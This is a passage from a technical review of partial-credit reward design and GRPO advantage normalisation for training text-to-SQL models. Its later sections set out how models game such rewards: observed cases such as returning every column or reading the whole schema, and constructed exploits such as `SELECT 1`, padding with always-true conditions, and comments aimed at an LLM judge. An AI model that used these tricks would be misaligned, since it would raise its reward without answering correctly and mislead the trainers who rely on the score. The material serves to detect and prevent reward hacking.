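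The gated score of Papicchio and colleagues fails the condition in a different way. The recombined result, in which every customer has the wrong city, scores 1, the same as Q1, and no gate threshold can separate the two.

Dominance is easy to guarantee for any set of components. The program checks the execution match first and returns 1 if the query passes. If the query fails, the program scores it on the partial components, with the total capped at a value below 1. Q1 then gets the same reward as the reference query, even if the partial components compare wording. For training, this seems better than a weighted sum that only just satisfies the inequality. But it still relies on the full-marks test, and dominance alone doesn't stop a model from [settling for partial credit](#).

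### Adding or multiplying

When a query fails the full-marks test, the trainer has to combine its partial scores. The method matters most for precision and recall, because a query can raise one while lowering the other. For example, returning more rows tends to raise recall and lower precision.

| | Precision | Recall | Average | F1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
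| Half right on both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Every row in a huge table | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The average scores the last query slightly higher than the second, although 99 percent of the last query's rows are wrong. The product of precision and recall can't be larger than either one, so a precision of 0.01 keeps the score at or below 0.01 however high the recall is. F1 also gives a low score in such cases but penalizes moderate errors less.

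Dai and colleagues reward only the recall of tables and columns, so a query that mentions every table and column in the database gets full marks on that component. But in the schema overlap reward of Pourreza and colleagues, unnecessary items lower the score.

A drawback of multiplying scores is that a single zero makes the whole product zero. Q6 has a schema overlap of 1 and a row overlap of 0. The average of the two is 0.50, but the product is 0, the same as for a query that gets everything wrong. Products also shrink quickly as factors are added. Four factors of 0.8 give only 0.41. It makes sense to multiply scores when a query can raise one by lowering the other, as with precision and recall, and to add scores that measure different kinds of progress, such as the overlap of the results and the overlap of the queries.

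A gate is a special case of multiplication in which one factor is 0 or 1. The strict reward of Rai and colleagues multiplies the results from several databases, and every result is 0 or 1.

### Caps, powers and schedules

A cap multiplies the partial score of every wrong query by a constant c below 1. SQL-ASTRA uses c = 0.8. In the gated reward, c = 0.5 would lower the score of the recombined result from 1 to 0.50, Q2 from 0.93 to 0.47, and Q3 from 0.83 to 0.42. The wrong queries stay in the same order, but the gap between them and a correct query grows.

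Adding the execution match to an overlap score has the same effect. If the execution match has weight w and the overlap score 1 − w, a correct query gets 1 and a wrong one gets at most 1 − w. Papicchio and colleagues rejected this combination, arguing that it adds nothing for correct queries, which already have an overlap score of 1, and reduces the influence of the overlap score on wrong ones. In the first argument, they overlook wrong results with perfect overlap, which only the execution match can separate from correct ones. They also report that the combination performed worse in practice, which is a reason for caution about caps, but they give no figures, so the result is hard to weigh.

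Raising the overlap score to a power also lowers partial credit, but it lowers small scores proportionally more than large ones. Squaring the gated scores turns 0.93, 0.83 and 0.69 into 0.87, 0.69 and 0.48. Raising the original scores to the sixteenth power gives about 0.33, 0.05 and 0.003. As the power grows, every score below 1 approaches 0, and the reward approaches an all-or-nothing test. A score of exactly 1 never changes, so a power can't fix the recombined result. High powers also remove most of the difference between the scores of poor queries, which a weak model needs early in training.

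A schedule reduces partial credit as training proceeds. For example, the cap could fall in a straight line from c₀ to 0 over T training steps:

cₜ = c₀ × (1 − t/T)

With c₀ = 0.5, a query with an overlap score of 0.8 would get 0.40 at the start of training, 0.20 halfway through and 0 at the end. The decay is meant to help the model while it rarely writes a correct query and to stop rewarding near misses once it often writes correct ones.

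Results from Papicchio and colleagues fit the idea that partial credit becomes less useful as a model improves. Their gated reward worked well for a 4-billion-parameter model, but at 14 billion parameters other rewards, including the all-or-nothing one, began to overtake it. They suspect that the 0.1 floor encouraged shortcuts in the larger model. This evidence is indirect because they compared models of different sizes, not early and late stages of one training run.

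Gradually lowering the cap on partial credit may also have less effect than expected. In a group with no correct rollout, dividing the rewards by their spread cancels the cap, so lowering it changes nothing there until it reaches 0. A trainer could instead give partial credit only in groups with no correct rollout. These groups become rarer as the model improves, so partial credit would fade without a schedule.

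### A complete reward

The following pseudocode puts these choices together. It is an illustration, and no training run has tested it.

```python
def reward(predicted_query, reference, database):
    result = run(predicted_query, database, read_only=True, seconds=30)
    if result is None:                    # error or time limit exceeded
        return 0.0

    if robust_match(result, reference):   # the full-marks test
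        return 1.0

    pairs = pair_columns(result, reference)
    if len(result.rows) == 0 or len(pairs) == 0:
        return 0.1                        # gate: nothing to compare

    n = count_matching_rows(result, reference, pairs)
    row_score = (n / len(result.rows)) * (n / len(reference.rows))
    column_score = (len(pairs) / len(result.columns)) \
                 * (len(pairs) / len(reference.columns))

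    return 0.1 + 0.4 * row_score * column_score
```

A query gets full marks if it passes the robust execution match of Chen and colleagues. If it fails, the program pairs the columns, which it can do here by name, and compares the rows using only the paired columns. The row score is row precision times row recall, and the column score is column precision times column recall.

| | Row precision | Row recall | Column precision | Column recall | Overlap | Reward |
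|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 (correct) | – | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |
| Q2 (repeated row) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Q3 (two extra rows) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Q4 (missing column) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Q5 (whole table) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Q6 (wrong year) | – | – | – | – | – | 0.10 |
| Q7 (invented column) | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

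The recombined result gets only the floor of 0.10.

Each constant has a reason, though some of the reasons are stronger than others:

- **30 seconds.** Yao and colleagues removed training questions whose reference query took more than five seconds or returned nothing. With the same filter, a limit of 30 seconds lets a correct query take six times as long as the slowest reference. The filter also ensures that the row recall never divides by zero. Read-only access stops a query from altering the database that grades the others.
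- **1 and 0.** Every correct query gets the same reward, so Q1 loses nothing for its subquery. A query that crashes or runs out of time has no result to compare.
- **0.1 for running.** This is the floor in both the tiered and the gated reward. It keeps Q7 below Q6 but is small compared with the reward for a correct query. The program adds the overlap on top of the floor, so even a small overlap makes a difference.
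- **0.4 for overlap.** Together with the floor, this caps partial credit at 0.5. A query that returns the right rows in the wrong order has an overlap of 1 and gets exactly that. If failed attempts earned nothing, a model would gain on average by giving up such a near miss for an attempt that succeeds more than half the time. With a cap of 0.8, the attempt would have to succeed more than 80 percent of the time. The exact value is still a judgment.
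- **No power.** Squaring the overlap would reduce the gap between Q4 and Q5 from 0.07 to 0.06, and higher powers would reduce it further. A weak model may need that gap.

The order is sensible except for Q6, which gets less than half as much as Q5 although it needs only one number changed. Averaging the overlap with the operation overlap from the previous section would raise Q6 to 0.23 and lower Q5 to 0.22. Q1 would stay the same, because the program never compares the wording of a query that has passed. But this version would depend on the wording of the reference query, which may be wrong.

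When the answer is a single number, the reward reduces to the three fixed tiers, since a wrong number matches no row. The reward also depends entirely on the full-marks test to recognize a correct query. `SELECT name, city FROM customers LIMIT 4` doesn't use the orders data, but it gets the full 1.00 because the first four customers in the table happen to be the right ones. Running the query on a suitable hidden database would reveal the error.

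## What does reward normalisation do to the chosen weights?

Weights set the size of each reward, but the model learns from advantages. When GRPO computes these, it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel the sizes the trainer chose.

The complete reward at the end of the previous section amounts to a weighted sum:

R = 0.5 × correct + 0.4 × overlap + 0.1 × runs

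A correct query scores 1 on all three components. The table shows this reward for three groups of eight rollouts. In the floor group, no query is correct, but seven of the eight run. The mixed group contains one correct query. In the overlap group, all the queries run but are wrong, and they differ only in their overlap score.

| Group | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Q6, seven copies | 0.10 | +0.38 |
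| | Q7 | 0 | −2.65 |
| Mixed | Q1 | 1.00 | +2.63 |
| | Q6, six copies | 0.10 | −0.33 |
| | Q7 | 0 | −0.66 |
| Overlap | Q2, two copies | 0.42 | +1.28 |
| | Q3, two copies | 0.37 | +0.52 |
| | Q4, two copies | 0.30 | −0.43 |
| | Q5, two copies | 0.23 | −1.38 |

The floor group has a mean of 0.0875 and a standard deviation of 0.033. Q7's reward is only 0.1 lower than the others, yet its advantage of −2.65 is the most extreme value possible in a group of eight. If the reward for running were 1 instead of 0.1, the advantages would be the same. A small floor is therefore a strong signal when no query in the group is correct.

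In the mixed group, Q1 raises the standard deviation to 0.304. The gap in advantage between running and failing is therefore 0.33, about a ninth of the 3.02 in the floor group. The size of the floor does matter here. If the reward for running were 0.5, the advantages would be +2 for Q1, 0 for Q6 and −2 for Q7, so training would no longer discourage the six wrong queries that run.

In the overlap group, the floor cancels because it is the same for every rollout, and the weight of 0.4 cancels as a cap does.

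Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged (apart from the effect of the tiny constant in the denominator). Only the order and relative spacing of the rewards matter. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the division rescales the whole group but keeps the relative weights within it. In the mixed group, the gap between Q1 and Q6 is nine times the gap between Q6 and Q7, both before and after normalisation. The weights have no effect when only one component varies.

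Normalisation can be useful because it gives partial credit its full strength while no rollout succeeds and weakens it once one does, without the trainer having to schedule the change. But it also means a trainer can't make an unreliable component harmless by giving it a small weight.

### When a minor component decides everything

Under the weighted sum of Pourreza and colleagues, a copy of the reference query earns 9 points and Q1 earns 8.10. In a group of seven copies of the reference query and one Q1, all eight queries are correct, but Q1 gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a crashing query gets in the floor group. The dominance condition can't prevent this because the group contains no wrong query. An all-or-nothing reward would have given all eight queries the same reward and left the model unchanged.

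Normalisation amplifies random errors in the same way. If a language-model judge rates seven of eight equally bad queries at 0.50 and the other at 0.51, the higher-rated one gets a normalised reward of +2.65. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in the update that is inversely proportional to the variance of the group's rewards, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound.

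Different combinations of components can also produce identical advantages. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two rollouts and two components, each worth 0 or 1. In one group the total rewards are 0 and 1, and in another they are 0 and 2. Both groups get advantages of −1 and +1. (The paper gives ±0.71 because it uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.) Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that the second group should produce a stronger signal, since its better rollout scores higher on both components.

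### The same groups under other scaling rules

The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call their version Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They object that the division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. With an all-or-nothing reward and groups of eight rollouts, it multiplies the update by 3.02 if one rollout is correct but only by 2 if four are.

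Batch scaling divides by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the training batch, which usually covers many questions. The version used here still computes the mean separately for each group.

GDPO, the method of Liu, Dong and colleagues, who developed it at NVIDIA, normalizes each component separately before adding them:

Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖ × (rᵢₖ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ)

Here rᵢₖ is rollout i's score on component k, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over rollout i's group. A component contributes 0 if all the rollouts in the group have the same score on it. GDPO then normalizes these sums over the batch, so that advantages don't grow with the number of components.

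The next table applies the rules to the same rollouts, treating the three groups as the whole batch.

| Group | Rollout | GRPO | No division | Batch scaling | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Q6 | +0.38 | +0.01 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| | Q7 | −2.65 | −0.09 | −0.42 | −0.45 |
| Mixed | Q1 | +2.63 | +0.80 | +3.87 | +4.16 |
| | Q6 | −0.33 | −0.10 | −0.48 | −0.52 |
| | Q7 | −0.66 | −0.20 | −0.97 | −1.04 |
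| Overlap | Q2 | +1.28 | +0.09 | +0.44 | +0.88 |
| | Q3 | +0.52 | +0.04 | +0.18 | +0.36 |
| | Q4 | −0.43 | −0.03 | −0.15 | −0.29 |
| | Q5 | −1.38 | −0.10 | −0.47 | −0.95 |

Without the division, the gap between running and failing is 0.1 in both the floor group and the mixed group, as the trainer intended. However, partial credit becomes weak where it is supposed to help, and hard questions may improve more slowly. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) simulated 6,000 questions with an all-or-nothing reward. After 150 steps, the quarter that had been hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Each simulated question had a single adjustable number in place of a language model, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size in practice.

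Batch scaling also preserves the chosen proportions, but the advantages now depend on which other questions are in the batch. If every group looked like the floor group, which is unlikely in a large batch, the batch standard deviation would be 0.033 and Q7's advantage would again be −2.65. The mean should still come from the group. With the batch mean, Q6 in the floor group would get −0.51, and training would discourage all eight rollouts just because the question was hard.

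GDPO limits each component's influence to its weight, but it still amplifies small differences within a component. If the overlap scores in the overlap group were ten times closer together, their advantages before the final batch step would be the same. Normalizing each component separately can also break the dominance condition. Suppose a correct result has a weight of 0.55 and avoiding subqueries has a weight of 0.45. In a group of eight queries, four are correct but use subqueries, three are wrong and use them, and one is wrong but avoids them. That last query earns a reward of 0.45, and each correct query earns 0.55. But before the batch step, GDPO gives the last query an advantage of +0.64 and each correct query only +0.38, because a point that only one query earns counts for more after normalization than a point that half of them earn. The complete reward avoids this problem because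 a correct query has the maximum score on every component.

Liu, Dong and colleagues also overstate what separate normalization preserves. In one of their examples, three rollouts each have a total reward of 1, which two of them get from the first component and one gets from the second. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, because the two normalized components are equal in size and opposite in sign, but the paper says the advantages would be nonzero. *BalCapRL* (2026) makes the more careful claim that equal totals do not in general lead to equal advantages when each component is normalized separately.

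DAPO, another variant of GRPO, filters the groups, as Luo and colleagues do. Bay and Yearick describe its rule as replacing groups in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. With an all-or-nothing reward, these are exactly the groups with equal rewards. With partial credit, the trainer has to choose between two rules:

- **Drop groups with equal rewards.** All three example groups stay, with the same advantages as under GRPO. The filter saves useless updates but does nothing to restore the weights.
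- **Drop groups with no correct query or only correct queries.** The mixed group stays, but the floor and overlap groups disappear. This prevents a small component from taking over, but it discards partial credit in the groups that need it most.

Either way, the trainer generates rollouts that it throws away. In the simulation by Bay and Yearick, filtering was the fastest method per training step but needed 3.5 times as much sampling. They also examined 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They estimate that with an all-or-nothing reward, all the attempts would receive the same reward in 44 percent of groups of eight. For 11.2 percent of the problems, the model succeeded on either all 64 attempts or none, so larger groups would hardly help with those.

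### One bad signal under several rules

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested what happens when a small reward component becomes the dominant one. A 4-billion-parameter model carried out household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld. It earned 10 points for completing a task, plus a reward with a weight of 0.1 for improving its predictions of its next observation. The table gives the average success rate over the last six checks during training.

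| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward, usual GRPO | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, usual GRPO | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, no division | 51.6% |
| Prediction reward, groups with no success dropped | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward, components normalized separately | 31.2% |

With the usual division, the model learned to make its observations predictable and stopped completing tasks. Reducing the weight didn't help. At weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the advantages peaked between 7.2 and 9.1, with no trend across the weights, and at most 1 percent of tasks succeeded. These values can exceed 2.65 because the program normalized up to 200 separate steps together. Gradually lowering the weight to zero also failed, as performance was already falling when the weight was still about 0.068. A faster reduction that finished before this point left the model at 40.1 percent. This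 supports the earlier objection to schedules.

Wang also replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance, which the model could not influence. The success rate fell to 23.4 percent, so even a component that the model cannot game may do harm when the division amplifies it. Without the division, the model did about as well with the prediction reward as without it (51.6 against 52.6 percent), so removing the division prevented the damage, but the prediction reward added nothing.

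Most of these settings had only one run, so the differences among the partial remedies are uncertain. The collapse is much better established, since it occurred in several runs and at three model sizes. A floor for SQL queries might not be as harmful, because a query has to run before it can be correct, whereas a model can predict its surroundings perfectly without doing the task.

### Does GDPO train better models?

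Liu, Dong and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calls, mathematics and code. For tool calls, one reward component checked the format and another, ranging from −3 to 3, scored the call. The mathematics reward had one component for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The code reward combined the share of tests passed with a length limit that applied only to fully correct programs. One version also rewarded programs that ran without errors. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

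| Task and model | Measure | Before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.88 | 30.18 | 32.81 |
| | Correct format | 4.74 | 76.33 | 80.66 |
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5 3B | Accuracy | 31.90 | 39.20 | 40.87 |
| | Correct format | 58.37 | 81.64 | 82.23 |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
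| CodeContests, two components | Tests passed | 47.3 | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| CodeContests, three components | Tests passed | 47.3 | 65.6 | 65.6 |

The tool-call results are the most reliable because they average five runs. On AIME, a set of competition problems, both methods lowered the models' accuracy, and GDPO mainly lowered it less while shortening the answers. For code, the gain in tests passed disappeared when the reward had a third component, although GDPO still produced slightly fewer programs with errors. This fits poorly with the argument that separate normalisation should matter more as the number of components grows.

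The 1.5B tool-call model trained without the division reached 29.26 percent accuracy, close to GRPO, but none of its outputs had the correct format. This may be because the division gives the format component a full-sized signal whenever all the calls in a group are equally good, and the model lost this signal. With a single all-or-nothing reward, dropping the division seems fairly harmless. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports 52.9 and 54.4 percent for two runs of Dr. GRPO on school mathematics, against 52.6 percent for standard GRPO, a difference no larger than that between seeds.

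An outside comparison gives GDPO less support. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of four sizes to write Python, using seven weighted components. The average scores of GDPO and GRPO over four benchmarks were within 0.2 points at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at 7 billion. Their own method, CorrGRPO, scored highest at every size, between 0.8 and 4.2 points above GRPO. It keeps the weighted sum but divides by a number that depends on the correlations between components and not on their scale. In the floor and overlap groups, where only one component varies, that number is 1, so the division doesn't change the advantages. The main code results don't include a run without the division, so it is unclear how much the correlations contribute.

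Liu, Dong and colleagues found that lowering the weight of the length component from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had surprisingly little effect on the share of overlong AIME answers from the 7B model, under either GRPO or GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. GRPO's division could explain part of this, but GDPO keeps the weights and showed the same pattern. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the small effect to the fact that keeping to the length limit is much easier than solving the mathematics problems.

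AIME accuracy was higher with a gate that gave the length reward only to correct answers. It rose from 50.2 to 53.3 percent with GRPO and from 53.1 to 57.7 percent with GDPO, which put the GDPO model above its starting point of 55.4 percent. However, the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 2.1 to 29.2 percent with GRPO and from 0.2 to 12.3 percent with GDPO. These results favor a SQL reward that gives credit for style or brevity only to queries that pass the full-marks test. Even with this gate, if every query in a group is correct, GRPO would turn a small difference in style into a full-sized advantage.

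## How do models game partial credit?

A model games a reward when it raises its score without making its answers more correct. This can happen even under the dominance condition, which requires every wrong query to score below every correct one. Because a full attempt may fail, training can favor a safe query that is always partly right over a full attempt that is sometimes completely right.

### When a safe answer pays better

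Suppose a full attempt at a question succeeds 30 percent of the time, earning 1 when it succeeds and 0.1 when it fails. The average reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. If an easy, incomplete query reliably earns 0.6, training will favor that query, and the model may end up never answering the question correctly.

More generally, let p be the success rate of a full attempt, f the average reward of a failed one, and s the reward of the safe answer. The full attempt has the higher average reward if

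p + (1 − p) × f > s

or, rearranged,

p > (s − f) / (1 − f)

With f = 0.1 and s = 0.6, the full attempt has to succeed more than 56 percent of the time.

The first form gives the most that a safe answer can earn without becoming the better choice. With f = 0.1, this limit is 0.91 for a question the model solves 90 percent of the time, but only 0.145 for one it solves 5 percent of the time. Partial credit is therefore most likely to backfire on the hard questions it is supposed to help with. A single cap for the whole dataset would have to be low enough for the hardest questions in it.

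The incentive to game the reward depends on the gap between s and f, so a trainer can also reduce it by giving a higher reward to honest attempts that fail. For example, the complete reward from the section on combining components gives 0.23 to Q5, the query that returns the whole customers table. If failed attempts mostly look like Q2, they get 0.42, and Q5 is never the better choice. If they mostly look like Q6, they get 0.10, and Q5 is the better choice until the success rate passes 14 percent. The variant that also scores the query's operations removes the incentive, because it gives 0.23 to Q6 and 0.22 to Q5.

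### Normalization makes it worse

The inequality compares average rewards, but GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, which favors the safe answer. In a group with four copies of Q5 and four full attempts, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 and otherwise earns 0.10, so its average reward is 0.28, more than Q5's 0.23. The last column of the table shows the average advantage of the four attempts minus that of the four copies of Q5.

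| Successful attempts | Probability | Difference in advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | −2.00 |
| 1 | 41% | +0.34 |
| 2 | 15% | +0.90 |
| 3 | 3% | +1.41 |
| 4 | 0.2% | +2.00 |

The average difference is −0.50, so training pushes the model toward Q5 even though the full attempt gets more reward. When no attempt succeeds, the division makes a small gap in reward count as much as a large one, as in the floor group of the previous section. In groups like this one, the break-even success rate rises from 14 to about 30 percent.

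Lowering partial credit hardly helps. As the weight of the overlap score approaches zero, the break-even rate falls only to about 25 percent, because even a tiny gap between Q5 and a failed attempt still produces a difference of −2.00 when no attempt succeeds. Without the division, the break-even rate returns to 14 percent.

The effect is strongest in groups of two. If the two rollouts' rewards differ, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1, regardless of the size of the gap. A full attempt paired with a safe answer therefore has to succeed more than half the time to be favored on average, however large the bonus for a correct result.

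### Can a dense reward be impossible to game?

A reward is impossible to game, in the strict sense, if no change to the model can raise the average reward while making correct answers rarer. For a single question, a model amounts to a set of probabilities, one for each query it might write. Take a correct query with a reward of 1 and two wrong ones with rewards a and b, where a is larger than b and smaller than 1. Now move a probability of ε from the correct query to the better wrong one, and a probability of δ from the worse wrong query to the better one. The average reward changes by

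δ × (a − b) − ε × (1 − a)

while the success rate falls by ε. If δ is large enough compared with ε, the reward rises. For example, a model that writes Q1 30 percent of the time and Q6 the rest earns 0.37 on average under the complete reward. One that writes Q1 20 percent of the time and Q2 the rest earns 0.54.

This works for any reward that gives different scores to two wrong queries, which is what makes a reward dense. Better components can make gaming harder, but they can't make it impossible. An all-or-nothing reward with a perfect test is safe because its average is simply the success rate. (In practice, false accepts break this guarantee.)

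A cap does limit how much the reward can hide. If no wrong query earns more than c, an average reward of R means that the success rate p satisfies

(R − c) / (1 − c) ≤ p ≤ R

If partial credit is capped at 0.5, an average reward of 0.6 could mean a success rate anywhere from 20 to 60 percent. Lowering the cap to 0.1 raises the minimum to about 56 percent.

This doesn't show that training will produce the harmful change. GRPO can only reinforce queries that the model already sometimes writes, and many changes that raise partial credit also raise the success rate.

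Nair and colleagues' reward error sensitivity doesn't help detect gaming, because it ignores whether an error raises or lowers the reward. A reward function that gives a higher score for an error can have the same high sensitivity as one that gives a lower score. Their approximation for training predicts that errors will disappear faster when the reward is more sensitive to them, but this holds only if the errors lower the reward. To look for gaming, a trainer should keep the sign of the difference in reward.

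### Gaming observed in training

The clearest case in SQL comes from Kulkarni and Srikumar. One of their questions asked in which city the badminton player Shevon Jemie Lai had won the most medals. CodeGemma-7B joined four tables and selected every column for every medal she had won, so the result included the correct city, Kuala Lumpur, but didn't single it out. The model kept using the same query for other athletes, changing only the name.

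This query earned 101 points, 1 for running and 100 for overlap. Since 100 is the maximum for overlap, that score can't have penalized the extra rows and columns. A correct answer earned 1,101 points, a failed query that ran could earn as little as 1, and a crash lost 100. A full attempt would therefore earn more on average than this query if its success rate were above 9 to 17 percent, depending on how often failed attempts crash. CodeGemma's success rate started at 49 percent on the main test set and 32 percent on a separate set of hard questions, so the 1,000-point bonus for a correct answer looks more than large enough to favor full attempts.

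The group size may explain why it wasn't. Kulkarni and Srikumar generated only two queries per question, so the advantages depended on which query had the higher reward, not on the size of the bonus. The break-even success rate against a safe answer was therefore 50 percent. This can't be the whole explanation, because SQLCoder-7B didn't learn the trick despite having the same reward and a lower starting accuracy of 31 percent. Perhaps it rarely wrote such a query in the first place.

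*TRUST-SQL* describes a different shortcut. Its models aren't given the schema, so they have to explore the database before writing a query. The reward includes 0.1 for following the protocol, which requires at least one each of four actions: exploring, proposing a schema, testing a query and submitting it. Without supervised fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to request every table and column in its first turn and finish in about four actions, the fewest that can earn the protocol reward. It scored 59.9 percent on BIRD, compared with 64.9 percent for the model that was fine-tuned first.

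*TRUST-SQL* calls this reward hacking and the resulting accuracy "largely illusory", since the model was supposed to find the relevant tables without reading the whole schema. But the model did write correct queries, and the reward didn't penalize reading the whole schema. The problem is therefore more a requirement missing from the reward than gaming of partial credit.

Another experiment in the same paper is closer to gaming. It gave a separate reward for proposing exactly the tables and columns used in the reference query.

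| Schema reward | Accuracy on BIRD | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | not given |
| Paid even if the final query is wrong | 52.7% | 6.71 |
| Paid only if the final query is correct | 64.5% | 5.64 |

The schema reward helped only with the gate. Without it, the model explored for longer and wrote worse queries than it did with no schema reward. Even with the gate, raising the reward's weight from 0.25 to 0.375 lowered accuracy to 54.2 percent and again sharply increased the number of turns. The paper gives only one accuracy figure per setting, but differences of around ten points are hard to attribute to chance.

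The gate also removes partial credit where it is most needed. If a component gives reward only when the final query is correct, it gives none to a group in which every query is wrong.

Other reports of gaming are closer to suspicions, including the "lazy" models of Yao and colleagues and the shortcuts that Papicchio and colleagues suspect in their largest model. In *ACE-SQL*, Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) suggest that reward hacking may explain why a dense reward for choosing columns did worse than a sparse one.

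### Exploits for each component

Anyone who knows the formula for a reward component can write a bad query that scores well on it. The table lists some such queries for the shop question. Only the first corresponds to a trick that a SQL model has been shown to learn for partial credit. The others are invented examples, with scores calculated from the formulas. They show where a reward is weak, but not how likely a model is to learn to exploit the weakness.

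| Exploit | Component | Score | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return everything: `SELECT * FROM customers` | Cell recall | 1.00 | Multiply by precision | Observed |
| Run anything: `SELECT 1` | Executability | 1.00 | Keep the floor small | Constructed |
| Use every table and column in the database | Schema recall | 1.00 | Use the Jaccard similarity, which gives 0.78 | Constructed |
| Return common values: `SELECT city FROM customers` | Cell precision | 1.00 | Require a match on a column that identifies the rows | Constructed |
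| Add nine conditions like `1 = 1` to Q6 | Condition score | 0.90 | Ignore conditions that are true of every row | Constructed |
| Add a comment to Q6 that says it selects the year 2025 | Judge | Up to 1.00 | Remove comments before judging | Constructed |

**Returning everything.** Precision penalizes a query that returns every customer more heavily on a large database than in this example. Q5 still earns 0.23 under the complete reward because four of the shop's six customers belong in the answer. If only four of 10,000 customers did, Q5 would earn barely more than the floor of 0.10.

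If any query that runs earns a minimum reward, or floor, a model can collect it with `SELECT 1`. This is attractive only if full attempts often crash, because a wrong attempt that runs also gets the floor. If every failed attempt crashes, `SELECT 1` and a full attempt earn the same average reward when the model's success rate equals the floor. That rate is 10 percent for a floor of 0.1 and 20 percent for the floor of 0.2 in *TRUST-SQL*. A trainer could also require the query to read a table that the reference query uses, but `SELECT id FROM orders` would satisfy that rule and is almost as simple.

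A model can game the entity match in ReEx-SQL by **using every table and column** in the database. Jaccard similarity is a weak remedy in the shop database, where the reference query uses seven of the nine tables and columns, so a query that uses all nine would still score 7/9. On a database with hundreds of columns, the similarity would be close to zero.

**Returning common values.** The query that lists every customer's city doesn't use the orders, but it has a cell precision of 1.00, a cell recall of 0.50 and a tuple cardinality of 0.67. Their average is 0.72, so the gated score ranks this query above Q5, which gets 0.69. The complete reward still gives the query 0.23, because it pairs the city columns and four of the six cities match. Names, unlike cities, identify customers in this example, so requiring a match on the name column would reduce the query's reward to 0.10 and leave Q4 at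 0.30. That rule would also deny credit to a query that found the right customers but returned only their cities.

Models can game partial credit by adding conditions that are always true. For example, Q6 gets 0 on Nair and colleagues' condition score because its only condition matches no row. Adding nine always-true conditions raises the score to 9/10 without changing the query's result.

Rai and colleagues found a similar weakness in the SQL reward of AgentTune, a public toolkit for training models that use tools. The reward accepted a query padded with `WHERE 1 = 1` if the model's final answer was "yes". On all 314 questions in their audit whose answer was yes, this combination earned as much reward as a genuine query. The toolkit's maintainers have since adopted a fix from Rai and colleagues, who found the weakness without needing a model to learn the trick first. This is a good argument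 for trying to exploit a reward by hand before training with it.

A model can game partial credit by pleasing the judge. In Reasoning-SQL's weighted sum, a favorable rating can add 2 points to Q6's score. Removing comments and reformatting the query stops the crudest attempts, but a judge may also rate certain ways of writing SQL higher, and reformatting can't eliminate the effect of every such bias.

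### Detecting gaming

The basic check is to plot each component alongside execution match on held-out questions throughout training. If a component rises while execution match stays flat or falls, the model is probably learning to satisfy the component instead of answering the question. Averaging each component over failed queries only makes this check more reliable. Otherwise the curve also rises when the model gets more questions right, since correct queries score well on most components.

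Held-out averages can miss gaming, though. On the main test set of 578 questions, CodeGemma's average overlap score was 0.73 points above its accuracy both before and after reinforcement learning. A wrong answer with full overlap counts as a whole question in the overlap score but adds nothing to accuracy. So if the test used the same overlap score as the reward, at most four of the 578 answers could have been wrong with full overlap. Yet Kulkarni and Srikumar saw the trick being reinforced during training. They kept the version of the model that did best on development questions, which may have seldom used the trick.

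Training rollouts also need monitoring, and some useful quantities are easy to count, such as the rows and columns a query returns, the conditions it contains, or the turns the model takes. In *TRUST-SQL*, the rising number of turns was a sign that the schema reward was too strong. Rai and colleagues also recommend tracking the gap between the usual reward and the reward with hidden databases, which would reveal a growing share of coincidental matches.

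Someone should also regularly read the failed queries that earn the highest rewards. A reader would have noticed CodeGemma's trick after a few examples. A program can help by replacing names and numbers with placeholders and counting how often each pattern occurs. A pattern that earns partial credit on many unrelated questions is suspicious, particularly if it selects every column.

Before training, the trainer can score a fixed set of bad queries, as in the audit by Rai and colleagues. For partial credit, the inequality at the start of this section makes such a test more informative. A script can generate the exploits in the table for every training question and record the highest reward as s. Several attempts by the starting model then give rough estimates of p and f. If

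s > p + (1 − p) × f

the safe answer already pays better than trying, and the trainer can lower or remove partial credit for that question. With GRPO's usual division, the test should be stricter, since the safe answer can win even when its average reward is lower. This procedure is a suggestion that no training run has tested, and it covers only exploits that somebody has thought of. Rai and colleagues give a similar warning about their own audit, which they say doesn't prove that a reward is correct.

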